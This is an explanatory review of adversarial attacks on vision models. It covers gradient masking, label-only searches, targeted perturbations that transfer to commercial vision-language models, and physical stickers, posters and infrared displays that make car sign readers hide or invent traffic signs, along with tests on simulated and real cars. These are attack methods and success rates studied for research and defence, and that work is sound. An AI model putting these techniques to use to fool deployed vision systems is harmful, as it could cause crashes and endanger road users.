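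The 64% to 69% measured on GTSRB is relevant to a stop sign, where nearly any error is enough for the attacker, but it doesn't show how often a 30 sign would be read as an 80. Some misreadings are also harder to force than others. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that getting a stop sign read as a speed sign was the hardest of the changes it tried, probably because the two look so different.

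### Why hiding the gradient does not help

One defence against gradient-based attacks is to train a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. In *SoK*, they explain it with a model whose output is almost flat around each training image. Small changes to a pixel barely affect the scores, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. But the label still changes a little further from the image. A substitute trained on the oracle's labels has a similar boundary without the flat area around it, so the attacker can use the substitute's gradient to find which way to change the image.

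Defensive distillation smooths a network's output by training it on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels. Papernot and colleagues found that this protected a digit model against attacks computed directly on it, but failed at every smoothing setting they tried when they computed the attacks on a substitute model.

They also tested adversarial training, in which the defender makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The table shows how often the defended digit model misread examples made directly on it and examples made on a substitute model.

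| Strength in training | Strength of attack | Made on the defended model | Made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With training at 0.15, the attacker who knew less about the model did better. This is a sign of gradient masking: the training had made the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the model's errors. A defender who tested only the direct attack would have thought the model much safer than it was. Training at 0.3 did protect the model against attacks of the same strength, but less so against stronger ones.

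How a defender carries out the training also matters. Google's service did not allow new adversarial examples to be added at every training step, so the researchers occasionally added large batches instead. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits. After six rounds of substitute training, it also misclassified every adversarial digit.

### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who relies on transfer cannot know in advance whether a given example will fool the target model. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) called substitute attacks unreliable for this reason. It searched for adversarial examples by querying the target model itself, which took many queries for each image.

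Like Papernot and colleagues, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes an online service that returns its top label and no scores. It aims for any wrong label. To force a chosen label, attackers often start with an image that the oracle already gives that label. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts with a real image of the target class and gradually changes it to resemble the image the attacker wants misread, while making sure the label stays the same. If the target is "8" and the attacker wants a 3 misread, the result should look like a 3 but still get the label "8".

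In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that finding a chosen label quickly gets harder as the number of labels grows. They altered an image increasingly in one direction and checked whether the target label appeared at any point. When the direction came from a picture of a class other than the target, the target label appeared 21% of the time with 10 classes, 3.6% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. The rates were 39%, 12% and 10% when it came from a picture of the target class.

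Yuan and colleagues' attack derives many different directions from a target-class picture, tests each with one query until one works, and uses the remaining queries to shrink the change. With 5,000 queries per image, it forced the chosen label on 81.0% of images with 10 classes and 30.4% with 100 classes, changing no pixel by more than 0.03. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it succeeded on 40.2% of images, but only because they allowed changes of 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness levels. Using 30 target-class pictures instead of one raised that rate to 77.4%.

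These attacks need new queries for every image, whereas a substitute attack uses its queries to train a model that can be reused. A successful targeted attack on the 10-class model took 1,628 queries on average for a single image, while one of the MetaMind substitutes needed 6,400 labels and was then used to attack 10,000 digits. Either number may be practical on a web service, but not when every query means driving past a sign, so an attack on a car's sign reader would have to rely mainly on transfer.

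An attack that uses only labels does not use the target model's gradient, so hiding the gradient offers no obvious protection. Adversarial training still helps. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on 10-class models, it reduced their attack's success rate after 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 5.7%.

### Chosen answers from current vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in words, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose a target from. Researchers usually choose a target picture instead and try to make the model describe an altered image as if it were that picture. The attack again depends on transfer. Many vision-language models use an encoder, a network that converts an image into numbers representing its content, and several good encoders are public.

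*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters an image until several public models represent it much as they represent a target picture, both as a whole and in its parts. The attack changes no pixel by more than 16 of 255 levels. In August 2026, the researchers sent 1,000 such images to each of several commercial models whose weights are secret. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of images with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The better of two earlier methods reached 32.3%, 68.3% and 71.3%.

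These rates are far above the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved with Clarifai, but the two tests measured different things. Jia and colleagues had each model caption the altered image and the target picture, then used another model, GPT-4o, to rate how similar the captions were. A rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. If the target showed a cat on a sofa and the model described a cat in a garden, the attack might well have counted as a success. Chance similarity cannot explain the results, because a weak older attack scored only 0.1% on average by the same measure across six other commercial models. The test shows that an attacker can often choose the subject a model reports, but not how often an attacker could force one exact label, such as "speed limit 80".

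Processing the image before the model receives it only partly reduces these rates. In a smaller test on six commercial models, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on unprocessed images and 80.3% after JPEG compression. The most effective of six filters, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered the success rate to 58.7%.

The gap between how often an attack causes any wrong answer and how often it causes a chosen one also depends on the quality of the attack. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports both rates for three vision-language models. The simplest version of its attack made LLaVA, an open model, answer wrongly on 67.7% of images but give the chosen answer on only 27.6%. The full version raised these rates to 99.6% and 96.4%. The large gap that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 was therefore partly due to the limits of the attacks available at the time.

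Some models are also much easier to fool than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when larger changes were allowed, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. Newer models are sometimes harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small commercial models judged whether altered pairs of images and texts matched. One existing attack succeeded on 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and 33% with GPT-5 Nano. Jia and colleagues found no such steady improvement. Their attack did worse on Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

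## Can a physical sign be altered so that a model misreads it?

An attacker who alters a real sign controls only the sign, and the pixels the model receives also depend on the road, the weather and the camera. Editing an image file, by contrast, lets an attacker set every pixel exactly. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the conditions in which a physical pattern must still work.

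Distance and angle change most as a car approaches. The researchers photographed signs from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). In a picture taken at 40 feet, a sign is an eighth as wide as at 5 feet and covers one sixty-fourth as many pixels, so the fine details of a pattern blur together. The sign also looks narrower from the side. Changing light, bad weather and dirt on the sign or lens affect the picture too.

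A camera may also fail to record a very faint change, so a physical pattern usually has to be visible. Printers cannot produce every colour that a computer can specify, and they get others slightly wrong. An attack on an image file can alter the background, but an attacker cannot control the background of a real sign, which changes as the car moves.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. In a later paper on detectors, Eykholt and colleagues point out that those tests did not vary the angle or distance.

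### Optimising over many views

The usual solution is to search for a single pattern that works, on average, across many views of the sign. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The version by Eykholt and colleagues is called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E_{x_i ∼ X} [ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The last term makes the pattern robust. X is the range of views, x_i is one picture of the sign from that range, and T_i moves, turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in that picture. The classifier f then labels the result. J is large when the classifier's output is far from y*, the attacker's chosen label, and E averages J over the views.

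The other terms keep the pattern practical. M is a mask that confines the pattern to certain parts of the sign, so it can pass for graffiti. The first term limits the size of the change, and λ sets that term's weight. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern uses colours a printer cannot reproduce.

This example uses invented numbers and only three views: near, middle and far. Pattern A has a J of 0.1 in the near view, 2.0 in the middle and 2.4 in the far view, an average of 1.5. Pattern B has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. A search that used only the near view would choose A, which fails when the camera moves back. A search that used the average chooses B, although B is worse up close.

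The average covers only the views in the set. Simulated changes in brightness or position can miss effects seen in real pictures, so RP2 also uses photographs of a real sign taken from various distances, at various angles and in different light. RP2 is a white-box attack, and the paper leaves black-box tests to later work.

### What RP2 achieved

The researchers built two classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguishes the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of American road-sign pictures, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German benchmark signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. In every attack, the researchers tried to make the classifier give a specific wrong label that they had chosen.

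For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted a misreading only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

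| Altered sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, covered by a poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, stickers like graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | No result given |
| Stop, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right turn, poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | No result given |

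Each stationary test covered only 15 positions, so a success rate of 80% means 12 positions. Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the stop sign with abstract stickers a score of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". The graffiti-like stickers failed at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and the classifier correctly classified the sign as "stop" at four of them.

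RP2 also worked on household objects. A single sticker on a microwave caused Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, to label it as a phone from nine of ten positions. A sticker on a coffee mug caused the classifier to label it as a cash machine from ten of 14 positions and to give another wrong label from the other four.

The main weakness of the road-sign tests is that the researchers cropped the signs by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign itself. When they later tried looser, partly random crops with the abstract stickers, the rate of misclassification as the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rate of misclassification as any other sign, which matters more for a stop sign, was 90% and 100%, respectively.

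### The objection from moving cameras

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car approaching an altered stop sign would read it correctly in most frames, because they expected the alteration to work only within a small range of distances. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would then still recognize the sign.

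In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of stop signs with three standard digital attacks, printed them at reduced size and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the shorter distance, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. At the longer distance it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. A coarser pattern, made using a classifier, worked better at the longer distance, where it reduced detection from 30% to 7%, compared with a reduction from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance.

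They also attached full prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running on a windscreen camera. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise, it treated altered and unaltered prints much the same.

These results support a narrower claim than the title makes. None of the three attacks averaged over different views, so the experiment showed only that ordinary digital attacks fail when the sign is viewed from a moving car, not that every pattern would. Lu and colleagues asked whether someone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and they acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it also targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. YOLO also missed more than two-thirds of the unaltered prints at the longer distance, which left little room for the attack to lower the detection rate further.

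Researchers designed RP2 for varied viewing conditions but had tested it only on classifiers, so in October 2017 Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Their paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, gives no detection rates and says the effect is too strong to need a significance test.

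The paper offers several explanations. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to a standard size removes much of the effect of distance and angle, so RP2's patterns may have faced less variation than the drive-by tests suggest. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern shifts within the box from frame to frame. YOLO also bases each prediction on more pixels than the 32 by 32 that RP2's classifiers received, and it can use the sign's surroundings.

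Lu and colleagues were right that success against a classifier does not establish success against a detector. But the RP2 group had made its patterns for two small classifiers, so showing them to YOLO tested only whether they transferred to a very different kind of model, not what an attacker could achieve by designing patterns for YOLO from the start. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

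### Patterns made for detectors

The RP2 group replied in 2018 with a hiding attack on YOLO v2. Eykholt and colleagues changed what the search minimises. Instead of comparing one output with a chosen label, the new version finds the highest stop-sign probability in any box and pushes it down:

J_d(x, y) = max_{s, b} P(s, b, y, f(x))

Here s is a cell of YOLO's grid, b is one of the boxes in that cell, and P is the probability that the box contains an object of class y, a stop sign. Once the highest probability is below the detection threshold, the probabilities for all the other boxes are too. The search also places and rotates the sign at random in the scene, because early patterns failed when the sign moved elsewhere in the picture.

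The researchers filmed each altered sign starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the frame. They generated the patterns using YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the patterns fooled it too. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
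| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

In 2017, Lu and colleagues had found no evidence that such a pattern existed. Under their majority vote, a car using YOLO v2 would have missed the sign outdoors, while one using Faster R-CNN would have seen it. The evidence is still limited, because each rate comes from only 209 to 249 frames, a few seconds of video. The paper also gives no matching rate for an unaltered sign, so the detectors might have missed the sign in some frames even without the pattern. The researchers did not film from a moving vehicle, and they noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could hide the pattern's details and make the attack fail.

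An appearing attack, which used stickers on a wall and a cupboard, also made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

*Seeing isn't Believing*, whose attack later studies call SIB, extended the tests to 25 metres and angles of 60 degrees. Its hiding patterns disrupt the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output, and the search for them uses images of the sign against backgrounds where stop signs normally appear. With the sign viewed from straight ahead, the realistic backgrounds raised the success rate on YOLO v3 from 31% to 53% of frames, and disrupting the intermediate layers raised it to 60%.

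SIB's hiding attack worked better from further away. Averaged over four angles, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. This is a problem for the majority-vote argument, which counts every frame equally. The SIB researchers argue that a car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres may not stop in time. They cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, so a car at that speed could detect the sign in every frame from 10 metres onward and still drive past it. At 30 km/h the braking distance is about 5 metres, so the car would probably stop in time.

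How well the hiding patterns worked on other detectors depended on the model the researchers used to make them. Four other detectors missed a sign made using Faster R-CNN in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. When the sign was made using YOLO v3, one of the other detectors missed it in only 10% of frames.

For its appearing attack, SIB places one pattern inside another. The whole poster fools the detector from far away, and its centre does so up close. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign, the chosen object, in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In sunshine, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres because of reflections.

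All these rates describe a detector's output on recorded video. Other researchers have since retested RP2 and SIB on complete driving systems and on commercially available cars.

### Attacks with light

Attackers who use posters or stickers have to alter every object separately, and people can see the change, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). The paper instead proposes putting a sticker with dots on the camera, which affects whatever the camera films but requires access to the camera.

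Light can alter how a sign looks without marking its surface. An attacker can cast a shadow across the sign, or light it with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice but leaves stripes in the picture of a camera that records one line at a time. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, compare several earlier methods. With a projector, an attacker can change the pattern and switch it on for a particular car, but people can see the pattern. Reflections from an infrared laser are invisible to people and show up in many cameras, but they often require a powerful beam, and the pattern stays fixed once it is set up.

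The June 2026 attack by Kühr and colleagues uses a small spinning display in front of the sign. Its infrared lights blur into a glowing shape in the camera's picture, while people see an almost transparent rotor. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely. The researchers simulated the display at many positions on the sign and chose the position that caused the most errors, without using the models' weights.

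The tests used a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Of the 12 models, ten were classifiers and two were detectors, YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN. The table shows how often five of the models failed to read the stop sign correctly when the display showed a full circle.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
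| ConvNeXt small, German signs | 40.69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base, German signs | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13.32% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 43.82% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two ConvNeXt models differ mainly in size, yet the attack nearly always worked on one and rarely on the other. Faster R-CNN missed the sign only with a different light shape at 20 metres. Each percentage comes from a 30-second video taken from a fixed position, so a rate of 100% shows only that the attack worked consistently in that setting. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small read every frame correctly when the display was spinning with its lights off, which rules out the hardware itself as the cause of the misreadings.

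The researchers also drove towards the 30 sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Across five runs, the seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames.

This attack does not control which wrong label the model gives, which limits the harm it can do with the 30 sign. In the stationary tests with the largest display, the models most often misread the 30 sign as "no vehicles". Some results were worse. In one test at 20 metres, ResNet-50's most common wrong label was "end of all limits".

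The spinning display works only on cameras without an infrared filter, and outdoors it works mainly at dusk or at night, because in bright daylight the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole shape. When the researchers added a filter to the same camera, the two classifiers they tested classified every image correctly. Some driver-assistance cameras are deliberately sensitive to infrared so that they work better in the dark, and a filter would reduce that benefit. The researchers did not test the attack on a commercial car.

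### Generated patterns that pass for artwork

In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* introduced DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses an image generator. Earlier appearing attacks such as SIB adjusted individual pixels and produced conspicuous noise. An image generator of the kind DiffSign uses starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that matches a written description. DiffSign adjusts the generator's inputs until a detector, YOLO v5, reports the chosen sign. A second model compares the picture with text and helps to keep out obvious features of the real sign, such as the word STOP. The result can look like a logo or street art, for example with a panda in it. (Signs that carry written commands for a model to read are a separate kind of attack.)

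The researchers printed patterns meant to be detected as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit sign and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table shows how often YOLO v5 detected the intended sign.

| Chosen label | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit 5 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

An appearing attack may not need to succeed in most frames. The researchers argue that even the stop-sign pattern's success rate at night could be enough, because some commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it. A hiding attack, however, may fail if the system detects the sign correctly even once.

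DiffSign also transferred well to six detectors that the researchers had not used to make its stop-sign pattern. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, these detectors reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. The researchers also compared DiffSign with SIB by pasting both patterns into 1,000 digital scenes. SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, the model its makers had used, but no more than 20.4% of the time on any of seven other detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. SIB's own paper reports better transfer for its appearing attack, with 8% to 56% success in outdoor video, though this is still lower than DiffSign's. Pasted images may therefore understate how well SIB's printed poster works.

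In a driving simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs but never for SIB's, because it recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its decision. In a survey of 121 people, 41% thought DiffSign's images were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for SIB's. Most participants still found DiffSign's patterns odd, but an odd poster by the road may not make anyone suspicious.

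DiffSign also fooled the sign readers in two commercially available cars, although the researchers did not know what recognition models the cars used. They drove each car past the patterns ten times per arrangement, with the pattern either ahead of the car or off to the side. One pattern was meant to register as a 5 km/h limit and another as a "children crossing" sign. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear so that a remembered sign could not count twice. The chosen sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of the runs. The researchers counted this as success whether or not the car slowed down.

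## Does a misread sign change what a car does?

An altered sign can cause a detector to misread it in most frames of a video without changing what the car does. A driving system also combines many frames, works out where the sign is and decides when to slow down, and these steps may remove the detector's error.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Earlier papers on hiding road objects had measured only how often the detector missed the object. Wang and colleagues fed the detector's errors into a complete simulated driving system and counted how often the car drove over the stop line.

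### From a label to the brakes

The detector passes its labelled boxes to a tracker, a program that links boxes across frames so that the car treats them as one sign instead of a new sign in each frame. The tracker starts following an object after the detector finds it in H consecutive frames, and drops it after the detector misses it in R consecutive frames. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6.

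A tracked sign is hard to hide because the detector must miss it in several frames in a row. Suppose that errors in successive frames are independent. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in 10% of frames, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. That chance rises to about 5% if the detector misses 60% of frames, and to 89% if it misses 98%. These figures are too low, because real errors tend to come in runs when glare or a bad angle lasts for more than one frame. But an attack that fools the detector in slightly more than half of all frames may still have almost no effect.

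A planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. For a stop sign, the car must start braking early enough to stop at the line. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. For hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h) and 20 metres at 35 mph (56 km/h). The car can stop at the line if the tracker already has the sign at that distance, but it will overshoot if the detector finds the sign later.

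### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

The researchers printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three attacks: RP2, SIB and FTE. Jia and Lu presented FTE in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They designed it to handle video from a moving car, where the sign's position shifts and the picture quality varies.

The researchers stood each sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They split this distance into nine ranges and used at least 400 frames from each to measure how often the detector missed the sign. In the simulator, a car then drove towards a virtual stop sign while a program deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the detector had missed it at that distance. The rest of the system consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance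 system. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds common on roads with stop signs.

| Attack | Detector | Component-level success | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

None of the attacks caused a violation, because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. In the SIB attack on YOLO v3, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, compared with 100% for an ordinary sign. The attack succeeded mostly at longer distances, where the car could miss the sign and still brake in time.

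The highest component-level rate, 71.2% for RP2, also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges. In the same tests, YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so the attack scored at or near 100% in five ranges where the detector would have missed any stop sign. An unaltered sign scored the same way has a "success rate" of 66.4%. The pattern made a real difference only within 10 metres, which is too close to matter at these speeds. The Faster R-CNN result is also weak evidence about trackers, because that attack barely fooled the detector.

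The zeros depend on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. When the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, it never crossed the line. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. At this gentler rate, which is more comfortable for passengers, the car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance FTE hid the sign in every frame.

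### Aiming at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE with the whole car in mind. They made two changes to the search for a pattern.

Earlier attacks trained their patterns equally on small and large signs. From a car moving at a steady speed, however, a sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. Between 40 and 20 metres away, for example, the car covers half the remaining distance, but the sign's width in the picture only doubles. The redesigned search weights each size by its share of a real approach.

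The other change was to concentrate on what the researchers call the system-critical range, which runs from the distance at which the detector can first find an unaltered sign down to the braking distance. A pattern that has to work at every distance works less well at each one, so it makes sense to ignore distances at which the car would detect the sign too late to stop.

| Attack and detector | Success in the critical range, original | Success in the critical range, redesigned | Violations after the redesign |
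|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

With both changes, violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs. Correcting the sizes alone produced violations in 20% of runs on average, and concentrating on the critical range alone produced them in 28%. The table omits three combinations of detector and speed because the car did not reliably stop in them even for an unaltered sign.

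The effect of FTE on YOLO v5 depended on how close the car could get before deciding whether to stop. At 35 mph, it had to decide by about 20 metres. The redesigned pattern hid the sign in roughly 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, so the car drove over the line every time. At 25 mph, the car could wait until about 10 metres. The pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car always stopped. The 10% in the table comes from a version with an extra adjustment that made the pattern smoother.

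The original attacks' zero rates for signs did not hold for a T-shirt that Wang and colleagues tested in the same simulator. The shirt's printed pattern makes a detector miss the person wearing it. The original design ignored the car's braking but still led to a collision in 47% of runs on average. Against YOLO v2, it already hid the wearer in 86% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, a distance that happened to suit the attack. A redesign that accounted for braking raised the average collision rate to 82%.

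These results come from a simulator that used detection rates from real video, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The simulated car had no map or second sensor that might have indicated the junction. The experiment shows that the earlier attacks failed partly because nobody had designed them for a whole car, and that a better-informed attacker could do much more. It doesn't establish how often either kind of attack would work on a car on sale to the public.

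### Four cars on a rooftop

Most of the same researchers later tested that directly, in work they presented in February 2025. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars and drove them towards altered signs on the roof of a car park. They told all the makers about their results and agreed with the companies to keep the tested models anonymous, so the paper calls the cars C1 to C4. It lists five models, one of which is a decoy: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

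C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They used the same three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. Because they had no access to the cars' own models, they made each pattern once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and stand-in detector, and the researchers tested each in three drives.

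Each run started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph limit sign, beyond the distance at which the car could recognise it, and continued past the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h). The researchers judged success by what the driver saw. A hiding attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car never showed the sign before passing it. For a speed limit they checked the display as the car went past, because all three cars with this function waited until they were halfway past the sign before showing the new limit. (A limit applies only from the sign onwards, so showing a higher one earlier might encourage the driver to speed up too soon.)

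Without an attack, every car displayed every sign. The table compares each attack's results on the cars with the transfer rates in the paper that introduced it.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The two successes were RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs but failed to hide the speed limit sign from it. The other 28 combinations never worked. FTE failed on every car, although it had the best record in the laboratory.

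The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% somewhat overstates the difference, because the original papers mostly counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole passes by the sign. The average also hides differences between the cars. Either of two patterns made C2 miss the stop sign every time, while the other three cars showed no effect.

Three runs is a small sample, since a combination with a true success rate of 60% would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed much, because a car gets many chances to detect the sign in each pass and the outcome never varied between runs. They also stopped at three because testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and with ten times as many runs the sunlight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

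The speed is a bigger problem. The researchers had to keep to the car park's speed limit, and at 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The cars therefore had far more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road, so the tests probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

### How a car remembers a sign

While investigating why there were so many failures, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory for a surprisingly long time. They parked a car, held up a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

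C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. C2 kept showing the stop sign until it had passed the empty spot. All three cars displayed a new speed limit when they reached the place where a sign had been, even if it had been gone for up to a minute. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization because the car clears the sign from memory when it passes the sign's position, not after a set time. C1 did not show this behavior.

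Keeping a detected sign in memory is sensible, because a lorry may block the driver's view of it. It also means that a pattern meant to hide a sign has to work throughout the car's approach, since the car will remember the sign after a single detection of perhaps a second. An attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there has to fool it only once.

Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the hiding attacks failed, but their results don't settle the matter. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have one. The cars' detectors, which outsiders can't inspect, must differ in other ways that matter at least as much.

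### Two formulas for success

To calculate the effect of memory, let d be the distance from which the car can detect an ordinary sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which it can detect and store a sign. The car travels vt in that time, so the approach consists of m = d/(vt) stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign. Let f_j be the attack's success rate in stretch j.

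A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, so its chance of success is the product of the rates:

SysHA = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. The chance of that is the product of the failure rates, and the attack succeeds in all other cases:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

Suppose an attack has an independent 80% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches of road. A hiding attack must succeed in all five to affect the car, so its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. A paper that averaged over frames would report 80% for both.

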